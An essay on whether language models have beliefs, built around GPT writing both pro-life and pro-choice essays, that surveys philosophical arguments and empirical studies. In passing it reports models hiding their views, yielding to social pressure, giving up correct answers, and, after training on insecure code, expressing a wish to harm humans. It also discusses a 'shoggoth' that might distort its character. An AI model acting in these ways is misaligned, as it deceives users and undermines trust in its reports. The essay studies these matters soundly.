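Shanahan's closest example to abortion is an imaginary politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public adores and half despises. A base model might continue "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult, with equal probability, and neither would be the model's opinion of him. If developers then train the model with raters who favor neutral answers, it might say "a well-known politician" instead. Shanahan thinks this changes the question only slightly, so that we are now asking which likely words the raters would approve of. By the same reasoning, an assistant that declines to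 take a side on abortion has no judgement about it to suspend.

One objection is that training may have produced something inside the network that deserves to be called belief, even though nobody intended it. Shanahan answers that the bare model doesn't make judgements, so its internal mechanisms, whatever they are, can't in themselves be sensitive to truth. He accepts that the model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but regards saying that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi was as a figure of speech. He thinks a system can believe something about the world only if it can check what it says against the world and revise it when the evidence contradicts it.

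Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects the common reading that he thinks a language model can never be more than a next-word predictor. He describes a series of increasingly sophisticated systems and says that it becomes more appropriate to speak of belief, without caveats, further up the series. In the 2022 paper, the series runs from a simple question-answering program through systems that consult websites or look at images to robots. He imagines one that makes guesses about an image, checks them, perhaps with a human's help, and then trains itself not to repeat the wrong ones. Talk of belief would be less problematic for such a system.

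A base model finishing an essay is at the bottom of this series. Assistants that search the web and run programs are higher up, so Shanahan's argument applies less strongly to them, as he would presumably agree.

### What a training goal leaves open

Shanahan infers what a model's internal mechanisms can be sensitive to from what the model is for, and this inference is open to question. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that skeptics go wrong here, because a system may keep track of what is true as a means to another goal. Natural selection, for example, favors true beliefs only when they help animals leave descendants, but an animal that is right about where the predators are will tend to leave more descendants.

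Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar reply to the "stochastic parrots" argument, which says that models trained only to predict words can do no more than reproduce patterns. They argue that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook. They also think the argument would wrongly imply that humans understand nothing, since human brains rely heavily on recognizing patterns.

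Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. It learned to produce legal moves nearly all the time. The researchers then trained a separate program to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and this program was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Because the second program might simply have learned Othello itself, the researchers also altered the model's internal activity as if a square had changed color, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Training on next tokens had given the model a representation of the board, which it used to predict moves.

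The continuation view doesn't depend on the separate claim, made by some skeptics, that models have simply memorized their training text. Shanahan himself says that a model isn't cutting and pasting pieces of its training text. The memorization claim seems wrong for Othello-GPT. Every Othello game starts with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all the games that began with one of them out of its training data, the model did just as well on those games as on the others. Another small network, trained on a kind of clock arithmetic, first memorized its examples and failed on new sums, then developed a general method and got the new ones right.

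So next-token training can lead a model to represent facts if those facts help with prediction. In the author formula, they help with $P(x \mid a, c)$. For example, representing where Burundi is helps a model predict what a careful geographer will write about Rwanda. But suppose that half of the authors are pro-life and half are pro-choice. Representing whether abortion is wrong would not help a model predict either group. It would have to represent which side the author is on and how people on that side argue.

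Levinstein and Herrmann's reply therefore gives much more support to the claim that a model has beliefs about Burundi or polar bears than to the claim that it believes abortion is wrong. (Someone who thinks careful writers tend to reach the right answer in ethics could resist this, but the tendency would have to be strong enough to improve the model's predictions.) Even with polar bears, we can't tell from good predictions alone whether the model is tracking what is true or what serious writers say, because the two are nearly always the same.

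### Knowing the world only through text

Shanahan also argues that a bare model has no access to anything outside its text. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller illustrated this worry by imagining a clever octopus. In Goldstein and Levinstein's retelling, the octopus listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people at either end, although it has never seen a tree or anything else they discuss. Then one of the people invents a catapult. The skeptic says that the octopus can't represent the catapult, and that a language model can't represent the world either.

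Goldstein and Levinstein are unsure what to say about the octopus thought experiment, but they doubt that it settles anything about language models. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes a model's internal states, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model. A representation also doesn't always have to be caused by what it represents. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both. A capable enough model might also form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce the text it sees, much as scientists do about things too small to see. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that there is little direct evidence that models do this. They add that an objection based on a lack of senses wouldn't apply to the many newer models that take images as well as text.

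Lack of senses is also an odd reason to deny that a model has moral beliefs in particular. A person who thinks abortion is wrong didn't form that belief by looking, at least not in the way she learned about cats.

The requirement that a believer be able to change its mind is harder to meet. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that you believe something only if you can give it up when the evidence against it is strong. Ordinary use doesn't change a trained model's weights, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the model can still respond to evidence because it learns from its context, and they cite results by Xie and colleagues in support. On their view, a model could have beliefs that last for one text, even if what its weights store never responds to evidence and so doesn't count as belief.

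The abortion example shows a difficulty with this reply. When GPT reads the pro-life opening, its predictions change, and in that sense it has learned something. But if the author formula is roughly right, it has learned who is probably writing, which isn't evidence about abortion. Xie and colleagues' results fit this description as well as they fit a model revising its beliefs about the world. To tell the two apart, we would need a case where the context gives good evidence that a claim is false but the author clearly still believes it. A reader with beliefs of her own would change her mind about the claim while predicting that the author will keep believing it.

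### Models as libraries

A library holds both pro-life and pro-choice books, and nobody thinks this makes it inconsistent. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that language models are a "cultural technology" like libraries and printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this into a position they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models pass on what humans have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

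One problem for bibliotechnists is that models write sentences nobody has written before, so copying alone can't explain how a new essay about abortion gets its meaning. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning.

Lederman and Mahowald answer with the example of a simple program that swaps the names in a sentence for other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program takes its words from human text and reliably keeps the original sentence's structure. A program that picked words at random might also produce an English sentence, but only by chance, like sand blown into the shape of letters. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models are like the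 first program. The models' output is intelligible because their training text is, and if they were trained on gibberish they would produce gibberish. So GPT's essays can have a meaning even if GPT means nothing by them.

They then raise a problem they find harder. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person, and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no human author had ever used it for him, so the reference can't come from the training text. They also describe a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters, then names and discusses parts that didn't exist until it drew them.

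If the model has no intentions, perhaps the reference comes from somebody else's. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The raters who took part in post-training may supply it. But models without post-training could probably do the task too.
- The model's creators may have intended its words to refer, as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures. But then the same network would refer to Robespierre if one team built it as a chatbot, and not if another built it to measure the probability of sentences.
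- The user may have intended the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a program producing random prompts could hit on the same request by chance, and the answer would seem to refer just as well.
- Readers may give the name its reference by how they understand it. Lederman and Mahowald think this is the most promising option, but it seems too generous. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before wet days, people could learn about the weather from it, and the frog still wouldn't have said anything.

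The puzzle disappears if GPT-4 intended to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", and interpretationists can accept that it did if this intention explains its behavior well. For Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation is fairly accurate, covers many different situations and is easy to use. A model told that Lu is a professor of French history might say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation from the model's weights and training data is correct, but nobody could use it to predict the answer. The explanation that the model believes Lu is a French history professor is easy to use and mostly predicts the answer correctly.

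Lederman and Mahowald claim only that novel reference is some evidence for belief. They have some sympathy for bibliotechnists who deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. This doesn't seem a very big concession, since a reader can still work out from the description who fits it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it gives us little reason to think the model has a belief about abortion. A librarian, unlike a library, has beliefs, but she can hand us the best book on each side without revealing what she thinks.

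### Whether the essays mean anything

Some philosophers think bibliotechnists concede too much. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat, and everyone else naturally takes her to mean the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, although her listeners had every reason to interpret it differently. They think the same holds for all words, because any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely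 many languages, and something about the speaker has to settle which one she is using. The intentions needn't be conscious or explicit, so a child who has no concept of meaning can still have them.

They support the second premise by describing how a model works. It turns text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Training then teaches the model which tokens tend to follow which. So if it has any beliefs, they are about the statistics of tokens, and if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. Asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita would remember something about the subway, but they say the model has no memories of either place.

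Parts of this argument are too hasty. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that although each token starts out with a fixed list of numbers, every layer adjusts that list using the earlier tokens. By the later layers, "bat" in a story about a cave can have quite different numbers from "bat" in a report on a cricket match. The reply to Shanahan also applies to the claim that a model trained on tokens can have beliefs only about tokens. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, and it represented the board.

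Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs seem to mean something because we read them as if a competent speaker had written them, as we might read an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. They call the result "ersatz meaning". This pretense is often worthwhile with a chatbot, because when we interpret an answer in the way that makes it relevant to our question, we usually learn something true.

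Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object to Lederman and Mahowald. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose writings happen to match ours word for word. A model trained on those writings would end up with the same weights and produce the same text, so they argue that models respond to the statistics of the training text and not to whether it is intelligible. However, a photocopier would also make identical copies of an English page and an English* page, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. They also give a better reason for treating models differently, which is that a model, unlike a photocopier, changes the text.

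If they are right, GPT's two essays don't contradict each other, because neither means anything. It wouldn't follow that GPT has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a man who knows no French might read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script, and he would have plenty of beliefs whether or not his sentences meant anything. Besides, the second premise is that models lack the relevant attitudes. Someone who thinks models have beliefs and intentions will reject it, so the argument adds little to the case for the continuation view.

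### Instability

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious challenge to the view that language models have beliefs is that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behavior. This makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal or acting on any one picture of the world. We should expect this sensitivity on the author formula, since a small change in wording can be strong evidence of a different author.

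They suggest two replies but think both need more work. One is that each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varying outputs, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes. If the second reply is right, GPT might have a view about abortion and hide it in at least one of the essays.

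The second reply suits an assistant better than a base model, which has no user to please. It makes belief very hard to rule out from text alone, because a defender could attribute any contradiction to insincerity. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves call the evidence about models' behavior inconclusive. They expect the question to become easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a network but not inside a person.

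## The view that the model has beliefs it can argue against

On the belief view, GPT has beliefs but can write text that contradicts them, as a debating coach can. The two essays on abortion are a poor test of this because we don't know in advance which of them GPT would reject, if either. A claim that nearly everyone rejects is an easier starting point.

### A false passage about polar bears

The post *Beliefs and Dispositions in Language Models and Ourselves* describes a two-step test. The first step was to write three sentences, beginning "Despite what many people think, polar bears do not live in the Arctic", and have GPT-3 continue them. GPT-3 wrote about coconuts, invented a scientific name, and added that polar bears are more closely related to weasels than to other bears.

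The author then put the paragraph in quotation marks, typed "The passage above is" after it, and looked at the probabilities for the next word. GPT-3 gave "false" a probability of 86 percent and "inaccurate" and "incorrect" 3 percent each. "Wrong" and "FALSE" were also among its ten most probable words. At temperature zero, it would have answered "false" every time.

The author took this as a sign of something like belief, partly because he had just done the same thing himself. He didn't believe his second and third sentences, but they were what came to him after he wrote the first. Nobody would conclude from this that he has no beliefs about polar bears. GPT-3 also wrote nonsense when the context called for it, and rejected that nonsense when the context called for a verdict. The quoted passage describes polar bears as tropical, so whatever made GPT-3 reject it must have come mostly from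 the weights. He concluded that the weights implicitly contain something very much like beliefs, although GPT doesn't ruminate on them or work to make them consistent, as he does with his own.

This was a single trial in 2022, on a model that is now very old, with a passage that was obviously false. The post also doesn't report the same test on a true passage. People often quote a passage and comment on it to correct it, so GPT-3 might have favored "false" whatever the passage said.

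In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test similar to the polar-bear test, asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain number is prime. The models nearly always began their answers with "yes" or "no", were often wrong, and then made up a justification. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but in a new session it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent.

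These models often wrote claims that they would reject in another context, because their own first word had led them into error. But all the claims they had to check were false, so a model with a habit of answering "no" would also have done well on that check.

### P(True) and calibration

To rule out a habit of that kind, researchers need to mix true claims with false ones. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) did this with four base models from Anthropic, the largest with 52 billion weights. The post cites this paper to support its own conclusion.

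Their method is to show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the proposed answer is (A) true or (B) false, and stop just before the reply. The probability that the model then gives to "(A)" is what they call P(True). A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the answers are right:

$$\Pr(\text{the answer is correct} \mid P(\text{True}) = p) = p$$

When a calibrated model gives answers a P(True) of 70 percent, about 70 percent of them are correct. A model that labeled every answer false would be badly calibrated.

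Kadavath and colleagues took questions from a large collection of tests and used each question twice, once with the right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent. Calibration generally improved with model size.

Judging its own answers was harder for the model, perhaps because it tends to find them plausible. Without any worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. With 20 examples it was much better, and answers that scored above 50 percent were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. (The model had no direct way of telling that the answers were its own, so it was judging them as it would judge anyone's.)

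These results depend on the format. When the researchers replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", the largest model chose that option too rarely, and its accuracy and calibration got worse. Someone who defends the belief view has to say that this format makes it harder to find out what the model believes, which is reasonable up to a point, since people also do worse on badly designed exams.

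Models can also be calibrated without being asked to judge anything. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models answer each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments with four families of models, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion weights.

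They explain this calibration as a result of training. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a certain set of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. It could predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from its favored answers to those questions, and training will probably produce such an easy improvement. To make this adjustment, the model needs some information, before it writes the first word, about how likely it is to give each answer. Calibration should therefore be worse when a model works through a problem in writing and can't predict its answer in advance, which is what they found for mathematics.

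Post-training often made the models overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022, but they could mostly correct it by raising the temperature to 2.5, which suggests the information was still in the models. More recent work is less encouraging. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering are well calibrated on some older tests but poorly calibrated on several newer ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports average gaps of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in mathematics, and finds that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes the overconfidence worse.

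This isn't much of a problem for the belief view, since overconfident people have beliefs too. But it does mean that an assistant's tone is a poor guide to how strongly it believes something. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing reward a model for guessing when it is unsure, much as exams reward students. Some of a model's false statements may therefore be guesses rather than beliefs.

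### Is "false" only the likelier comment?

The commenter on the post objected that "false" is just the more likely remark. On this account, it happens to be true only because the people who wrote the training text were trying to say true things.

Good calibration doesn't answer this objection. If Nakkiran and colleagues are right, a system that is good at predicting which answers appear in text should also be well calibrated.

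However, "the likelier comment" describes what the model produces without explaining how. Probably nobody had ever written a comment on tropical polar bears related to weasels, so GPT-3 had no usual comment to repeat. It may have predicted the comment by tracking whether the passage was false, and there is some reason to expect models to learn this in training. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows that false statements tend to appear together in news articles, so a model can better predict the rest of an article if it registers that an earlier statement was false.

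We can distinguish the two explanations only where what people commonly write is false, as with popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a human. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. If larger models are better at predicting text, and the text repeats the superstition, we would expect this result on the commenter's account.

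The result is weaker than it looks, because Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right. They also left open whether a model might "know" an answer that it would give under a different prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on the same questions if they could see the possible answers before choosing, and that larger models did not do worse than smaller ones in that format. The models may have had the truth available but failed to produce it in the original format. Or the lettered options may have made the prompt look like an exam, where the text that follows a question is usually right.

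More recent models reject most of the misconceptions that people accept. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 popular myths, such as the claim that we use only 10 percent of our brains. Two models accepted 8 percent of the myths, and the other two accepted 22 and 24 percent. In the human results used for comparison, people accepted 51 and 63 percent. So these models weren't giving the answer that most people would give.

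The models may still have been giving the answer that most text gives. People who think we use only 10 percent of our brains rarely write about it, whereas people who know better write articles with titles like "Ten myths about the brain". Koopman and Zuccon mention this possibility themselves. The right answer was also "false" for every item, so a model that says "false" too readily would have answered correctly too. All four were post-trained models whose developers had taken some care over their data.

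Controlling the training text is the best way to remove this doubt. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that merely matched frequencies would prefer the correct solution half of the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights preferred it 59.0 percent of the time, although models with 26 million weights or fewer did no better than chance. The larger model's preference is small, but the frequency of the answers can't explain it.

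This is probably because correct solutions all follow the same rules, so learning the rules helps to predict all of them, while each random error has to be learned separately. If so, the commenter is wrong to contrast the more likely comment with the true one, because in some subjects a model finds the more likely comment partly by learning what makes comments true. Someone could still object on other grounds that the result isn't a belief, because GPT has no senses or can't check its answers against the world.

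### Facts and verdicts about abortion

The post doesn't report what happens if we quote one of the abortion essays back to GPT-3 in the same way. The next word would probably describe the kind of text, as in "The passage above is an argument", since an essay makes too many claims for a single "true" or "false". It would be better to find P(True) for each claim separately.

Some claims in the opposing essays are ordinary factual ones. A pro-life essay might say that fertilization produces a cell whose DNA differs from the mother's, and a pro-choice essay might say that the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Both claims are true, and informed writers on both sides accept them, though they disagree about what the DNA shows and whether the court was right. Having these facts therefore helps a model predict text from either side. Presumably, a capable model would give both claims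 a high P(True) and give a low one to the claim that *Roe v. Wade* banned abortion.

We could then repeat the polar-bear test with material about abortion. Suppose we give a model an opening that says *Roe v. Wade* banned abortion. The model writes three fluent paragraphs that depend on this claim, but calls the claim false when we ask about it separately. On the belief view, the model would have argued against something it believes, in this case a fact about a court ruling.

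The claim "Abortion is wrong" is different because humans have no accepted answer about it. Kadavath and colleagues explain that P(True) concerns whether an answer is correct by the accepted truth of the wider world, "according to humans". If a model gave the claim 50 percent, this could reflect an even split among the people who write about it, the lack of any view, or only the tendency of P(True) to stay near 50 percent when the prompt contains no examples. We also can't check whether the model is calibrated, because there is no agreed list of right answers to compare the number with.

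The mathematics experiments suggest why training might teach a model the facts about an issue without teaching it which side is right. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* says the preference for correct answers might fail when errors are internally consistent. Learning the rules behind such errors helps prediction as much as learning the correct rules. Pro-life and pro-choice writers each argue from a fairly consistent set of principles. If there is a right answer about whether abortion is wrong, at least one side must be mistaken, but its mistakes don't look like random errors in arithmetic, so there is no similar reason for training to favor the other side.

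This difference seems to depend on whether the writers a model learns from agree, or at least disagree in a pattern that favors the truth. It doesn't quite match the difference between facts and morals. Nearly everyone who writes about slavery today says it was wrong, so a model would probably call that claim true in many contexts. The post remarks that it might be hard to get sensible arguments from GPT against a position that nobody questions. But writers' answers to some factual questions in the abortion debate, such as when a fetus can first feel pain, depend partly on which side they are on.

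Moral claims pose a special problem because we can't run the misconceptions test on them. We would need a moral question that most text answers wrongly, and people would have to agree that the answer is wrong. So even when a model firmly says that slavery was wrong, it is harder to reply to somebody who says that this is only the more likely comment.

Some sentences can also be read as either a factual claim or a moral one. "Every abortion ends a human life" could mean that an abortion kills a living organism of the human species, which is a biological claim, or that it kills someone with a right to life. A model may mark the sentence "true" in response to the biological claim alone, or "false" in response to the moral claim alone. Testing whether a model has a view on abortion therefore requires asking about the two claims separately.

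A person can know the facts about an issue without having a settled opinion on it. A reporter who has covered abortion cases for twenty years, for example, may know every ruling and still not have decided whether abortion is wrong.

### People who argue against themselves

Debating coaches and lawyers regularly argue for conclusions they reject, and nobody infers that they have no opinions. Psychologists have found, though, that playing a role or deliberately considering the opposite view can change what people think.

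Models seem to be much more vulnerable to this than lawyers. Koopman and Zuccon had a language model write passages defending the psychological myths, then gave them to the four models to use in answering. Three now accepted 41 to 65 percent of the myths, while the fourth accepted 4 percent. The instruction to use the passage may explain part of this change.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, avoided that instruction. They made seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a fresh session, each model first answered the question normally. If it was right, the researchers told it that some reasoning supported another choice, showed it the argument it had written earlier, and asked again. The most stable model, a version of Qwen3.5, gave up 17.5 percent of its correct answers. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4 percent, and a small Llama model gave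 up 97.3 percent. (None of these is among today's strongest models, and the researchers had switched off any extended reasoning.)

This counts against the belief view for the weaker models. In Schwitzgebel's account of belief*, a model's dispositions should stay fairly stable unless it gets new evidence, and an argument it can produce on demand for any wrong answer isn't much evidence. The Llama model seems to have had the right answer only until something else appeared in its context. The stable models more plausibly believed their answers, though even they gave up about one in five.

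When Nikeghbal and colleagues added that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session, every model changed its answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model that could see its earlier answer tended to stick to it, but that this tendency largely disappeared when the researchers told it the answer came from another model. In both studies, models were more likely to agree with an argument or answer when it was presented as their own.

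The same thing happens to people. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 volunteers in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some volunteers rated general principles, and others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email. Afterwards they read three statements aloud and explained their ratings. By then, a strip of paper carrying some of the original statements had stuck to the back of their clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Somebody who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a switch.

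The volunteers corrected slightly less than half of the reversed statements, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine percent of the volunteers accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the explanations and unanimously found that 53 percent of the volunteers had argued at least once for the opposite of their stated view. Volunteers noticed more of the reversals when their opinions were strong (a choice of 1 or 9), but they still missed almost a third.

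Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people never had real opinions on the statements they failed to correct, because then about half of the Swedish population would have no real view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. If the volunteers did have beliefs, arguing sincerely for both sides within a few minutes doesn't prove that a speaker has none. This removes one argument against GPT having beliefs, although it gives us no positive reason to think that GPT has a view on abortion.

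The comparison is also imperfect because the volunteers were tricked about what they had said, and giving GPT a pro-choice opening involves no such trick. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a test closer to the survey on fifteen models. Each model chose the better of two AI-written replies and gave its reasons. The experimenter then thanked it for choosing the other one and asked it to say more. Nine models went along with the switch in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six did so in 4 to 33 percent.

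That looks much better than how people did, but the models could check their first answer, which was still in the context, and the people in the park couldn't. When Wu had the models give their first choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7 percent of the false attributions, up from 1.5 percent, though six models still caught nearly all of them. Social pressure was far more effective than deception. When the experimenter described the models' choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in about 91 percent of the time.

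Like the volunteers, the models were also easier to mislead when their first preference had been weak. On the belief view, this is because a weakly held opinion is easier to lose. The continuation view explains it equally well, since the context makes either continuation likely when the choice is close.

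## Whether the network, the character or the conversation would be the believer

When we ask whether GPT believes that abortion is wrong, we assume that there is one thing, GPT, that could have the belief. This assumption is harmless for a debating coach who argues the pro-life side in the morning and the pro-choice side in the afternoon, because the same person argues both. A language model can argue both sides in the same second, if one user has led it to write as a committed opponent of abortion and another has led it to write as a committed supporter of abortion rights. Both conversations use the same weights, and a single chip may be working on both at once.

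The two conversations may involve one believer with contradictory beliefs or two believers with one belief each. On the continuation view, nothing believes anything. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calls this the individuation problem and points out that even people who regard a model's mental states as a useful fiction face it, since they still have to decide which outputs come from the same fictional mind. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) calls the search for the thing we are talking to a dead end. But until we know what the believer would be, we can't say whether the two conversations contradict each other.

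The believer could be the network, the character the model is playing, or the conversation. The chip is easy to rule out, because a company may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and each chip may be serving several unrelated users at the same time.

### The character

In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, a writer known as janus published the essay "Simulators". The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the essay's main idea by comparing GPT with physics. The laws of physics determine how a storm develops, but they aren't a storm and have no goals. GPT determines how a text develops in much the same way. Janus calls the network a simulator, and the people and things in its texts simulacra.

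In a story janus tells, someone asked GPT a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. GPT was completing a text both times, but only the second text called for an intelligent answer.

On this account, our two conversations involve one simulator and two simulacra. The pro-life writer believes that abortion is wrong, the pro-choice writer believes that it isn't, and the simulator has no opinion, so none of the three has contradictory beliefs.

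Murray Shanahan, writing in 2023 with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, compared a chatbot to an actor in an improvised play. They added that the network may not have settled on a single part. Suppose you play twenty questions with a chatbot and ask it to think of an object. It tells you that the object is small and not alive, and when you give up, it says it was thinking of a pencil. If you have the software generate that last reply again, the chatbot may say it was a key, which fits the earlier answers equally well. A person would have had one object in mind all along. Shanahan and his co-authors describe the chatbot as a "superposition of simulacra", a range of possible characters that the text so far doesn't yet distinguish. (An assistant that can write private notes before it replies could write down its choice, and then it would have one.)

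An opening such as "The debate about abortion turns on" could come from a writer on either side. Until the text favors one side, there is no character with a view on abortion, and the view of the character that then appears may depend on which words the model randomly samples. This is an odd way to acquire a conviction, although many people hold theirs because of where they happened to grow up.

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in 2026, applies the same idea to assistants. They compare the network to an author who must work out her characters' psychology. In a story that a base version of Claude completed, Linda wants David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this well, the network has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute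 beliefs to a network but sensible to attribute them to Linda, David and the Assistant.

Much of the evidence Marks and colleagues give concerns the odd ways the effects of training spread. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm humans, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues attribute these results to a change in the network's picture of who is speaking. Somebody who sabotages code is probably malicious, and somebody who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

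The bird example suggests that a change of character can change what an assistant says about plain facts. But the network contains the model of the character, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge when they write that "(the LLM's model of) the Assistant's psychology" predicts its behavior. Suppose the network has a state that means the current writer thinks abortion is wrong. A representationalist would not count that state as evidence that the network thinks so. On the character view, the state could be the writer's own opinion. Whether it is depends on whether the writer is the kind of thing that can have opinions.

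### Whether a played character's belief is more real than Hamlet's

In the play, Hamlet believes that his uncle murdered his father, but nobody actually has that belief, however good the actor is. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. If this is right, the beliefs of a pro-life writer played by a chatbot are presumably no more real than Hamlet's.

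Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, give the best current defense of characters as believers. They argue that if interpretationism is true, many characters plausibly have minds, though they don't claim to prove interpretationism. Under interpretationism, a character has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the most efficient way to predict it accurately. They compare this with following a "glider" in the Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid. A glider is only a pattern of squares turning on and off, but following it is a much easier way to predict what the grid will do than calculating every square.

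In the film *Cast Away*, Chuck is stranded on an island and befriends Wilson, a volleyball with a painted face. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck's brother joins him and that the two men separately predict Wilson's behavior from what they take to be his thoughts. We'd have no reason to expect their predictions to agree, because nothing the ball does could correct either of them. But if two users disagree about whether a chatbot character will refuse a request, they can check by making the request.

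We can also ask a character in a chat what it thinks about abortion and then check whether its later replies fit its answer. We can't do this with Hamlet, because the play contains no answer and a director could only make one up.

But answering new questions isn't enough to have a mind. Keeling and Street describe a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. The Queen responds to things nobody planned, and Callum can predict her by remembering how much she dislikes bards who speak out of turn. Even so, Keeling and Street deny that the Queen has a mind, because we can predict everything she does from Roberta's beliefs and desires. Roberta's mind also explains what happens when the players break character to argue about the rules, so two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, explain the game better than four.

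So their argument supports attributing a mind to the pro-life writer only if no mind in the network is playing her the way Roberta plays the Queen. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the network contains such a mind. They describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could distort the character, much as an actor playing Hamlet could have him demand higher pay for actors. At the other end, the network has no aims of its own and is like an operating system on which characters run.

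Keeling and Street give two reasons for rejecting the shoggoth, the idea that there is a mind in the network behind the character. One is that several copies of a model, or even different models, may contribute to a single conversation, so no one network is behind the character. This reason isn't very convincing, because they also argue that a character can survive a move from one copy to another. If so, it is hard to see why a mind in the network couldn't survive it too.

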